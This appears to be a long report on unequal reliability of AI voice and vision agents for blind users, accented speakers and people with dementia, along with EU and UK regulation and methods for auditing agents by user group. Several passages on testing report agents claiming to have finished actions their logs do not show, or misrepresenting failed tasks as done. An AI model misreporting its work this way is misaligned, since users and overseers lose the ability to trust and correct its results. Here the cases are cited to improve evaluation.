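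Hu and colleagues want the user to confirm high-stakes values. But if the agent asks, "Is the dose 200mg?", a user who photographed the label because she couldn't read it can't answer without another source, such as a second photograph, the pharmacy's record or one of the electronic tags that some pharmacies attach to medicines.

Sending a blind user to another person takes away some of what she wanted from the agent. The people Dey and colleagues interviewed valued having to ask their families for less, and they already saved medical and financial questions for a person they trusted. Many would probably accept being sent to a pharmacist about a dose. But a woman with a pregnancy test might prefer a reading clearly described as uncertain to a refusal that leaves her to find a sighted person.

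An agent can't always tell how much is at stake. Confusing pears with peaches seems harmless unless somebody in the house is allergic to one of them. Hu and colleagues' proposal lets users add their own settings to cautious defaults, which seems the best way to reconcile safety with independence. A user could, for example, ask for a second check on every tin of fruit and none on fizzy drinks.

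## The extra work of people whom speech systems mishear

People whom a speech system mishears repeat words, choose other words or change their accent until the system recognizes what they said. They do more of their extra work during the conversation than blind users, who do much of theirs after an agent has answered or acted. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) asked 215 Americans who speak under-represented varieties of English what they do when voice technology fails them. Of these, 83% said they repeat themselves, and half ticked "I just stop using it".

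### Repeating, rephrasing and a "white voice"

The 86 participants in Atlanta were mostly Black, and the 61 on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi and Louisiana included Black and French Creole speakers. The 43 in Miami Beach were university students and staff who were Hispanic Caribbean, Black Caribbean or Black American. The 25 in Tucson were mostly Native American, including speakers of Yaqui, Navajo and Tohono O'odham. Between 2023 and 2025, participants at all four sites answered questions online or in an interview about smart speakers, phone assistants, dictation and automated phone lines.

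| What people do when the system fails (%) | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 87 | 75 | 84 | 84 |
| Slow down | – | 69 | 72 | 76 |
| Speak louder | – | 59 | 84 | 88 |
| Change their words | – | 54 | 60 | 72 |
| Do the task by hand | – | 59 | 77 | 80 |
| Ask another person | 10 | 21 | 37 | 36 |
| Stop using it | 48 | 36 | 56 | 80 |

Atlanta had an earlier questionnaire with a single option for changing how one speaks, which 58% ticked.

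The figures show what people do but not how often they have to do it. Liang and Wassink also had no comparison group. White Midwesterners sometimes have to repeat themselves to their phones too, so the 83% doesn't measure how unequal the work is. The 80% in Tucson who said they stop are 20 people, and it isn't clear what they stop doing. Liang and Wassink take the answer to mean giving up the technology completely, but all the participants had said they used voice technology regularly. Many probably meant that they give up on one device or one task.

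About half of the participants (51%) chose an option saying that assistants take their words out of context and "either don't work or do something I didn't want". That option combines failures users can see with wrong actions they may not notice. One Gulf Coast participant said Siri often calls the wrong person because it doesn't understand names with Black cultural roots. A caller notices this mistake as soon as the wrong person answers, but if an agent sent money to the wrong contact, the user might not find out for weeks.

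Some participants change their accent. One does this with Siri to get an immediate result: "I put on my white voice when I use it." Another spoke slowly and deliberately, as if to a foreigner, which worked but felt awkward. A participant in Tucson described thinking about their speech far more than in daily life. These speakers have to monitor their pronunciation while working out what to ask for.

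Changing accent probably helps, since Koenecke and colleagues found more errors in clips with more features of African American dialect. But it also hides the problem from the company. If a bank compared error rates among its real callers, the gap would look smaller than it is, because some callers would have changed their accents to be understood.

The failures also affect how people feel about their own speech. "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language," an Atlanta participant said. A participant in Tucson always wondered what they were doing wrong, despite knowing that it wasn't really their fault. Some blind people similarly blamed their own photographs for an app's mistakes. According to Liang and Wassink, Gulf Coast participants expressed the most self-blame and were the least likely to stop using the technology.

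*Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Wenzel and colleagues with 108 participants. When a voice assistant made many errors, Black participants reported lower self-esteem and a less positive mood, while white participants did not. Even if a system made errors equally often for everyone, those errors might therefore still affect some users more than others emotionally.

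Most of Liang and Wassink's participants haven't given up on speech systems. Three quarters would give voice samples to improve them, and 63% would pay for a version that understood them better. The rest chose an answer saying they should be paid instead. About 81% expected a system to understand them at least 75% of the time. That is a modest standard for an agent, because at 75% a caller would have to repeat one detail in four, and some of the repeats would fail too.

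### Commands read by people with dementia

People with dementia may find it harder to adjust their speech, and speech recognisers already make more mistakes with it. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The average word error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for those with mild impairment and 32% for those with dementia. At 32%, about two of the six words in "Alexa, turn the bedroom light on" would be wrong. The difference between the first two groups was not significant, but the gap for dementia remained after adjusting for age, education, race, gender and experience with voice assistants.

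Both versions of Whisper were small enough to run on a laptop. The larger one had a narrower gap, so the best current recognisers would probably do better. But the test was easier than real life. People read from a script, and the researchers left out four with severe impairment, some of whom had completed only two or three commands. They also dropped the one command that contained a phone number, because the recognisers made many errors with it for everybody, but an agent that changes bookings or moves money needs this kind of detail.

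The participants with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly than the others. Quieter speech had more errors, so speaking louder may help. Slowing down, which 71% of Liang and Wassink's participants outside Atlanta do, is less certain to help. The smaller version of Whisper made more errors with slower speech, and Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which slowing recordings to a quarter of their original speed reduced accuracy. Callers don't speak that slowly, but stretching out every word could still increase errors.

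The gap between people with dementia and everyone else was widest for commands that control home devices. For reminders, the recognisers did about as well for both groups, but a misheard reminder may be much harder for people with dementia to catch. Suppose a woman with dementia asks for a reminder to feed the dog at seven, and the assistant confirms it for eleven. To correct it, she has to remember what she said, notice the difference and interrupt. She can't rely on noticing later either, because she set the reminder in case she forgot.

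Dementia may make a wrong confirmation harder to notice, though this is an inference. Cohn and colleagues argue that errors "may go unnoticed" and that long corrections add to the mental load, but their participants only read commands and never had to check a confirmation. If the inference is right, two groups with the same WER could have very different numbers of uncaught errors.

Cohn and colleagues suggest letting users or their carers review doubtful transcripts later, alongside the recording and without time pressure. A daughter who checked the transcript that afternoon could correct the misheard time for the dog's dinner. But she would also hear what her mother had said to the assistant, so the researchers want the user to control who gets access.

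### Checking by ear

Even people with good memories have trouble checking details that an agent reads aloud. Cohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which many users struggled to spot speech recognition errors as they happened. The caller has to compare each detail from memory while the agent is saying the next one. With a text message, she can compare the booking code with her ticket letter by letter, or ask someone else to look.

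A wrong detail also tends to sound as plausible as the right one. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* describes a recogniser that turned "upper right canine" into "upper left canine". Even researchers checking the written text for mistakes had to be vigilant to catch this. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) gives the example of amoxicillin becoming ampicillin, a different antibiotic. Errors in a booking code are even harder for the caller to notice, because no letter is more plausible than another. If the agent heard an M as an N, she may well hear the M she expects when it reads the code back over a poor line. Some mistakes are inaudible, such as "Clark" for "Clarke", so she would confirm the wrong name.

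Reading details back takes only seconds and lets an attentive caller catch errors such as "fifty" for "fifteen". It works badly for people who are hard of hearing, can't keep a number in mind or have trouble following the agent's language. It also confirms only what the agent heard, not whether it acted on it. In the simulated call where an agent claimed to have updated an address but made no tool call, the agent could still have read the address back correctly.

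Spelling the name would distinguish Clark from Clarke, provided that the caller spells confidently and the recogniser can tell her letters apart. In Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the recogniser often couldn't. Spelling is likely to be hardest for people with speech impairments. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite word error rates of up to 49% for people with a severe stutter, who would have to say a surname letter by letter.

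A written summary is the best of these checks for codes and amounts, but it excludes callers who can't read easily or can't receive messages. A blind caller can use one only if it works with her screen reader. Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026) mentions a person registered as blind who found some AI chatbots incompatible with screen-reading software. Sending the summary to an email address the caller has just dictated is also risky. If the agent misheard the address, the summary goes to a stranger or to nobody, and the caller can't use it to catch the mistake. An address or phone number already on file would be safer.

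Transferring callers to a person helps those who can't use any of the other checks. Healthwatch North Yorkshire quotes a patient with learning difficulties and speech problems, who only wanted to order a prescription, as saying the AI system "won't understand me like a real human". But a transfer doesn't help anyone who can't wait, such as a worker on a ten-minute break, or anyone who calls when no staff are on duty.

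In Rotherham, patients have gone to their doctor's surgery in person because an AI receptionist called EMMA struggled with their Yorkshire accents, according to Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026). *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports complaints from British patients who didn't see a doctor at all because an AI receptionist couldn't understand them. These complaints don't show how common the problem is, but callers who are too ill to travel can't go to the surgery instead.

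### One booking, two systems

Suppose a woman phones an airline to move her flight to 14 May. She gives her surname, booking code, email address and the new date. System A recognises all four correctly, reads them back and changes the flight. System B mishears everything except the date. She repeats the other details, but it still can't find her booking, so she waits for a member of staff, who takes everything down again and makes the change.

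| Minutes (illustrative) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the details | 2 | 2 |
| Repeating three of them | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting for a person | 0 | 9 |
| Giving the details again | 0 | 3 |
| Confirming the change | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 17 |

The flight is on 14 May in both cases, so both calls count as completed tasks, and the score doesn't include the 14 extra minutes. If the airline counted every transfer as a failure, this call would get the same score as one in which the caller hung up and missed her flight.

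The same thing can happen between groups using one system. If one in 20 callers from one group gets the longer call, and one in four from another, the groups average 3.7 and 6.5 minutes respectively, though task completion is 100% for both. Call length also doesn't measure all of the extra work, such as the accent a caller may have put on for her second attempt.

### Medical notes that somebody else checks

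The woman knew that the airline's system had misheard her, but a patient misheard by an AI scribe may not. The scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician, rather than the patient, then checks.

Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one such scribe with different accents. They kept the words of five consultations the same, changed the voices and compared the scribe's summaries with correct transcripts. Neither the patient's accent nor the doctor's significantly changed the number of errors. The accent test had only 70 consultations, though, mostly with clear synthetic voices, according to *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test*. That is about five for each accent in each role, too few to rule out a moderate gap. In a separate test on non-medical recordings, recognition was much worse for people with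 a phonological impairment, which affects the pattern of sounds in their speech.

Most of the errors in the accent test were omissions. A clinician can't spot an omission by reading the note alone, and has to remember that the patient mentioned something that isn't in it. This gets harder if she reviews the notes after several more appointments.

There is little other evidence by patient group. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations have dealt mainly with English speakers in straightforward appointments. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* blamed some of the errors they corrected on accents or unclear audio. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that scribes repeated interpreters' mistakes in the notes from simulated English and Spanish consultations. A patient who needs an interpreter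 would probably also need help to read the English note and find the mistake. None of these studies measured whether clinicians miss more errors in some patients' notes than in others'.

Clinicians already have many errors to catch in notes drafted by AI scribes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31% of them, often in information about allergies or medication. Patients sometimes find errors that the clinician missed. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a case in which a scribe left the word "null" out of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage that the test hadn't found.

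*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, describes a patient with a communication disability who knew that AI had produced their notes. The patient read the notes in the NHS app and found that they didn't match what the patient had meant to say. In a poll for Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments may not have involved one, but patients who don't know that a scribe was used have little reason to look for its mistakes.

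## European and British rules on group outcomes and human oversight

The law gives limited protection to people whom an agent serves badly. The European Union's AI Act sets strict duties for AI systems used for certain purposes, such as scoring loan applicants. These duties don't apply until December 2027, and they won't cover most of the shopping, email and banking agents described so far, which have other purposes. In Britain, the Consumer Duty already requires banks and other financial firms to monitor whether some groups of customers get different outcomes, whatever technology the firms use.

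### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest rules, apart from its bans, cover "high-risk" systems. They apply to the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the business or public body that uses it.

*Article 13* of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that include the system's accuracy. "When appropriate", the instructions must also include its performance for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on which the provider intends it to be used. The article doesn't explain when a breakdown by group is appropriate. The word "on" also fits a loan applicant being scored by a system better than it fits a customer giving instructions to an agent. OpenAI's researchers drew the same distinction between third-person and first-person fairness. A court could still decide that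 a bank uses a voice system "on" its callers.

Another line in the same article, which isn't qualified by "when appropriate", may help callers with an accent more. It requires the provider to disclose "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy. If the provider's own tests had shown far more errors for Scottish callers, it would presumably have to tell the bank that bought the system. A provider that had never tested accents might reply that it didn't know. That excuse is weaker for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, where the wording is "known or foreseeable". The information goes to the deployer, and the article gives customers no right to see it.

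*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch. A provider could make all of this possible and still have overseers who miss six in ten silent errors, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did.

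*Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, although a bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules for financial firms.

Article 16 requires providers to make high-risk systems comply with two EU directives on accessibility. For example, a blind recruiter might oversee software that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use. If the software marked doubtful rankings only in colour, she couldn't identify them with a screen reader, and the provider would probably be in breach. The directives cover whether she can perceive and operate the controls, but they don't limit how much longer each check takes her than it takes a sighted colleague.

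National laws based on the European Accessibility Act, an EU directive, have applied to online shops and consumer banking since June 2025, with an exemption for the smallest firms. A shop's or bank's AI agent may therefore have to work with a screen reader even if it isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act.

### Later dates and older systems

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

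The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to an update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Providers still have no official standard for reporting a system's accuracy.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Replacing a speech recogniser could qualify, since a new one can be far worse for a particular accent. But a provider that tests only average accuracy might see it improve and conclude that nothing relevant had changed.

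### Shopping, email and banking agents

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on the list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). That purpose includes whatever the provider promises in its sales materials. An email agent that only handles tasks such as exchanging a keyboard or forwarding a staff roster isn't high-risk, however badly it serves speakers of a dialect, because those tasks aren't on the list. The same agent would probably be high-risk if the provider sold it for sorting job applications. Whatever its risk class, an agent that deals directly with people must make clear to them that it is AI, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

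A bank's agent that only answers questions about spending is also outside the list. Credit scoring is on the list, but helping a customer fill in a loan application is not, according to the examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services*. It is less clear whether the list covers a voice agent that takes down the application. Suppose a caller gives her income as £60,000, the agent records £16,000, and the scoring software rejects her. The draft guidelines treat linked AI systems, including agents, as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. The voice agent would then probably count as part of the credit-scoring system, and its speech recognition would fall under the same duties.

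A well-meant feature could also make an agent high-risk. The Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use and defines it as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. A voice agent that listened for frustration to decide when to transfer callers to staff would probably meet that definition, but one that transferred them after two failed attempts would not.

The Commission's examples place some speech recognition tools outside the high-risk category. Software that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords for the call-taker isn't high-risk as long as it doesn't classify the calls. Nor is a tool that transcribes and summarises an interview about welfare benefits, if the official deciding the case was present and can check the summary. This exemption relies on the official to catch the tool's mistakes. If the tool mishears some accents more often, applicants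 with those accents depend most on the official's memory and patience.

All these examples are the Commission's interpretation, and the classification guidelines are still a draft. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

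### The consumer who checks her own agent

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes (see Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Someone who uses an agent to manage their own shopping or bank account therefore has no duties under Article 26, but nobody is required to give them the training or support an overseer must receive.

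It is more natural to read Article 26 as giving oversight to the deployer's own staff or contractors than to customers, who are people the system affects. But the article refers to "natural persons", not employees, so it doesn't strictly rule out naming a customer as the overseer. A bank might argue that a customer who approves every payment is overseeing the agent. This argument is weak, because the bank would have to make sure that each customer had the competence, training and support to do the job.

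The choice between these readings matters only for high-risk systems. The Act has no oversight requirement for an ordinary shopping agent, even though the customer may be the only person who checks the result. A freelance translator who uses the same agent for her business counts as a deployer, unlike the shopper, but this gives her no more help with checking.

### The Consumer Duty

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must regularly monitor the outcomes customers get from the firm's products, communications and support, and find out whether outcomes for any group differ from those of other customers with the same product. If customers are getting poor outcomes, the firm must take appropriate action. Its board must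 review the results at least once a year.

The FCA pays particular attention to vulnerable customers, meaning those whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Poor health, bereavement, low financial resilience or limited skills can all make someone vulnerable. A caller with dementia would usually qualify, and so might one who speaks little English. The monitoring rule covers any group of customers, so the bank also has to consider a Glaswegian whose accent causes speech recognition errors, even though that alone doesn't make him vulnerable.

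Suppose a bank's voice agent answers 100,000 spending questions a month, 5,000 of them from callers with one regional accent. It gives these callers a wrong total 12% of the time and everybody else 4%. The overall error rate is 4.4%, so if the bank had a target of 5%, it would see nothing wrong. Yet callers with the accent get 600 wrong totals a month, 400 more than they would at the other callers' rate.

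The gap alone wouldn't prove a breach, because the Duty doesn't require identical outcomes for everyone. The bank might point out that customers can type their question or speak to staff instead. That would be a reasonable defence for failures that callers notice, if the wait for staff was short. But those options wouldn't help a caller who believed the wrong total and so had no reason to try them.

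To defend itself, the bank would need evidence of what happened to customers. Word error rates, such as those NatWest's researchers measured, would help locate the cause, but the bank would also need to know how often each group got a correct answer and how often a wrong answer sounded right. For failures that callers noticed, it would need to know how long they spent repeating themselves and waiting for staff. It should also check whether wrong totals led to overdraft charges or missed payments. Complaints, a usual source for this kind of monitoring, would miss the wrong totals that callers believed. After changing the recogniser or adding a confirmation step, the bank would have to measure the gap between groups again.

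The FCA's Consumer Duty fits this agent much better than the AI Act does. It covers the bank's spending assistant as well as its credit scoring, and it concerns what customers experience after release. But it is vaguer, since the FCA sets no limit on how much worse an agent may perform for some accents than for others, and it wouldn't cover a shop's agent.

### Measuring a gap without knowing who is calling

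A bank can calculate those 12% and 4% error rates only if it knows which callers have the accent. Banks don't normally record this, and a postcode is a poor substitute because many Glaswegians live in London. Information about disability or ethnicity is even harder to collect, because EU and British data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include health and ethnic origin. Accent isn't one of these categories, and a label such as "Yorkshire" is probably ordinary personal data, but "Nigerian" may reveal a caller's ethnic origin.

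Software that guesses accents from recordings can create legal problems. The AI Act bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race. The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, which might cover a test set but is less certain to cover a bank that labels every live call.

Before the Digital Omnibus, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data to measure bias, and only in exceptional cases. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so a shop could use such data to measure bias in a shopping agent. The use must be strictly necessary, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article expressly does not oblige these newly included users to look for bias. According to the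 National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked for a strict necessity test and robust safeguards.

The conditions are demanding. The firm must show that synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be good enough, which it can fairly argue for accents, given the doubts about synthetic voices. It must also keep the data from other parties, which seems to rule out sending the labelled recordings to the company that made the recogniser. And it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it may be unable to test the next model on the same recordings.

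Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 similarly lets organisations use data on ethnic origin and health to review whether different groups get equal treatment. They may not use the data to make decisions about individuals, and must stop using a person's data if she objects in writing. A bank may therefore analyse such data, but customers still have to be willing to provide it.

A panel of paid volunteers avoids many of these difficulties. Volunteers can describe their own accents, as they did for NatWest's researchers, so nobody has to guess. A bank could keep the recordings for testing later models and share them with the recogniser's maker if the volunteers explicitly consented to both. Consent must be freely given, so a bank should be careful about recruiting its own staff, who may find it hard to refuse. Some people with dementia may be unable to give valid consent themselves, and people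 who have given up on voice systems are less likely to join.

A panel can measure the gap under test conditions, but not how often it harms real customers. To measure that, the bank could ask a random sample of callers to describe their accent and to let staff check the call recording against their account. Staff would then find wrong totals that the callers had missed.

A bank could use the same approach to test how well customers can oversee an agent, by planting errors in a set of payments and asking blind and sighted volunteers to find them. Recording which customers use a screen reader would often reveal a disability without showing which errors they catch.

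## How to test and report an agent's reliability by user group

A company can compare user groups by testing its agent with volunteers who describe their own accents or disabilities, but it also needs tasks, scoring rules and enough people. An airline testing a voice agent that changes bookings, for example, can take most of its method from published tests, although few cover everything it needs. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, reviewed 91 evaluations and found only 13 that checked a database or log to see what the system had done. Of the 21 benchmarks that tested the outcome of a task, only 5 used real human speech.

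### Scoring one flight change

In one of the airline's tasks, the caller wants to move a booking from 10 May to 13 May. Flights on 13 and 30 May both have free seats, so an agent that mistakes "thirteenth" for "thirtieth" can make a valid change to the wrong day.

Ivry and colleagues, who came up with the Oak Street delivery example, propose a workflow called TRACE for scoring such calls. The tester first writes down the goal and the actions the agent must not take. Here the goal is one booking for the right passenger on 13 May, within a limit on time and turns. The agent must not move the booking to another day, even if it later corrects the mistake, and must not guess a date it didn't hear. A call succeeds only if the agent reaches the goal without doing anything forbidden. The tester also records whether attempts to clear up a misunderstanding worked and how many extra turns the user needed.

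In an invented example, Ivry and colleagues compare ten recordings of the Oak Street request with copies in which silence replaces the house number. The agent reaches the goal in all ten original calls and in eight of the altered ones. Successes fall further, from nine to six, partly because the agent twice reached the goal by a lucky guess at the missing number, which doesn't count as a success. Extra turns rise from 0.1 to 0.8 per call. Six of eight recovery attempts work, but this rate leaves out calls where nobody tried to clear anything up, so an agent that seldom asks questions could still score well.

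The airline should also record silent errors, whether customers catch them, and how long checking takes. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a test of agents that use engineering design software, counts a silent failure when the agent produces a valid object and reports that it has finished, but the object fails a check. The airline's equivalent is a call in which the agent says it has changed the flight but the database doesn't match the request. The paper also reports the share of completion claims that are true. If the agent claims completion in 450 of 500 calls and 414 of those bookings are right, the other 36 are silent errors, or 7.2% of all calls, and 92% of its claims are true.

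The airline has to compare these claims with the database, because a transcript can look fine when the booking is wrong. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents in 3,300 simulated calls about bank cards and found at least 27 cases in which an agent's words contradicted its actions. One agent told the caller it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but its log contained no cancellation. A language model isn't a safe judge either. In a second benchmark Advani studied, where agents use personal apps, judging models took long sequences of actions as evidence of success. Customers' ratings can also be unreliable, because a failed task can seem finished when the agent misrepresents the result, as *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found in tests of computer-use agents with simulated users.

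Transcripts also omit long silences and interruptions. Baali and Raj (2026), in *Inquesto Score*, tested 13 versions of a billing-support agent and found that a third of the failures were due only to timing, such as the agent taking more than three seconds to reply. So the airline needs to score the audio too.

After each call, participants would check the booking as they normally do, in the app, by email or with a screen reader, and then say whether it is right. The airline would time them. But at a silent error rate of 5%, 500 calls contain only 25 errors, too few for a useful comparison of who catches them. The airline could therefore plant errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with programmers. Each participant would get one extra booking with a planted mistake. This booking wouldn't count in the agent's score, and the airline would tell participants about the mistake afterwards.

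The airline needs to measure both the detection rate and the checking time, because an interface can speed up checking without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

### Which groups to compare

Each group should correspond to a way the call could go wrong. An accent can cause errors in speech recognition, while a dialect can also confuse the language model. A caller's first language can affect both, and also how easily she follows details the agent reads back. Age may affect her speech, hearing and memory.

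Disability and assistive technology need separate labels because people with the same disability may check an agent's work in different ways. A blind caller with a braille display can feel that the agent has written "Clark" instead of "Clarke", while one who uses only speech may hear no difference.

A broad label can hide the people the agent serves worst. An 80% task completion rate for "disabled callers" could mean 90% for three quarters of them and 50% for the rest, who have a severe stutter. NatWest's "other British" group had the same weakness. According to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), testers tend to leave out very small groups or merge them into a category such as "other", even when their members have little in common.

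Some people belong to two groups that the agent serves badly. A blind caller whose accent the agent often mishears gets more errors and has more trouble finding them. Separate results for blind callers and for callers with her accent would each understate her difficulty. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four accents, three age bands and whether the caller uses a screen reader already make 24.

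To learn whether an accent gap is ten points wider among older callers than among younger ones, the airline needs about four times as many tasks as it would to detect a single ten-point gap. Seshadri and colleagues report that their dialect gap grew with age, from about 12 points among people aged 35 to 54 to 19 among those aged 55 and over, but they tested each age group separately. The airline should therefore choose in advance a few combinations of traits where it has reason to expect trouble, and list the ones it didn't test. Since the law limits what the airline may record about ordinary callers, it should rely on volunteers' descriptions of themselves.

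### The same bookings for every group

Testers should give every group the same bookings. Otherwise, a group given more easily misheard dates, such as "thirteenth", would look badly served for reasons unrelated to its speech.

Fixed tasks also make a comparison more precise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compared two versions of a model on the same 104 booking tasks. The versions succeeded 53.4% and 62.7% of the time, with standard errors of more than three points each. The standard error of the 9.3-point gap was 1.1 points. It would have been about 4.8 points if each version had been tested on a separate set of tasks. Hard bookings are hard for both versions, so much of the variation between tasks cancels out.

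Simulation would give the airline a similar benefit by letting it run every booking in dozens of synthetic voices. Meyer and colleagues recommend this kind of test because their own simulated callers had various accents, but the scenarios didn't isolate the effect of accent. In TRACE, Ivry and colleagues add noise only to the first request and leave the user's later replies clear. The airline would need to change this so that the simulated caller keeps the same accent throughout the call, as a real caller would.

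Simulation is good for finding failures, such as a surname that the agent misspells in every Scottish voice. After fixing a failure, the airline should test the repair on bookings it didn't use to find the problem. The airline needs real participants to estimate the size of a gap between groups, because simulated users resemble some groups much less than others. Each participant would get the details of a booking and ask for the change in her own words. Real participants differ in more than accent, so fixed tasks improve precision less than they do in simulation, and the airline needs many of them.

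### How many tasks and people

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of tasks. With two equally large groups, each needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap between p₁ and p₂. For success rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives 291 tasks per group. The table uses a common variant that pools the two groups' variance and gives 294.

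| Difference to detect | Independent tasks per group | Tasks at four per person | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 70% success | 294 | 470 | 118 |
| 10% or 5% silent errors | 435 | 696 | 174 |
| 60% or 40% of planted errors caught | 97 | – | 97 |

The number of tasks needed to detect a gap between groups rises quickly as the gap shrinks. To distinguish an 80% success rate from a 75% one, the airline would need 1,094 independent tasks per group.

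The numbers in the third column are larger than those in the second because one person's calls tend to have similar outcomes. If the agent mishears a caller's surname once, it will probably mishear it again. With m tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between the outcomes of one person's tasks, the airline has to multiply the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For four tasks and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, which raises 294 tasks to about 470, or 118 people. Speech recognition may well produce a higher correlation. At 0.5, the airline would need 184 people per group, so it should estimate the correlation in a pilot. Planted errors don't need this adjustment because each person gets only one.

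Running the same booking many times doesn't replace testing new ones either. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu calculate a standard error of 7.3 points. Wrongly treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points. Extra runs show more precisely how the agent does on those 20 tasks, but not how it would do on others.

The airline also has to recruit from each group directly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system that fails 2% of the time for most users and 15% for a subgroup that makes up 1% of all users. An audit of 400 random cases would pass this system 85% of the time, although the subgroup's failure rate is three times the permitted limit. With random sampling, a guarantee for the subgroup would take 31,200 cases, only about 312 of them from the subgroup.

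### Success every time

A customer who often changes flights needs an agent that works every time. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same task. If the runs are independent and the agent succeeds 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, pass^5 is 59% (0.9⁵) for the first group and 33% (0.8⁵) for the second, so a 10-point gap in single runs grows to 26 points over five runs.

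The airline has to calculate pass^k for each booking and then average the results, because bookings differ in difficulty. GPT-4o completed about 61% of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks in a single run. Its pass^8 was about 25%, compared with the 2% expected if every task had a 61% chance of success, because it completed some tasks nearly every time.

Newer models show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested several models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success, at 58%, but second by pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, at 47%. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 18%.

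If the agent succeeds in c of n runs of a booking, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. The simpler 0.8⁵ gives 33%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

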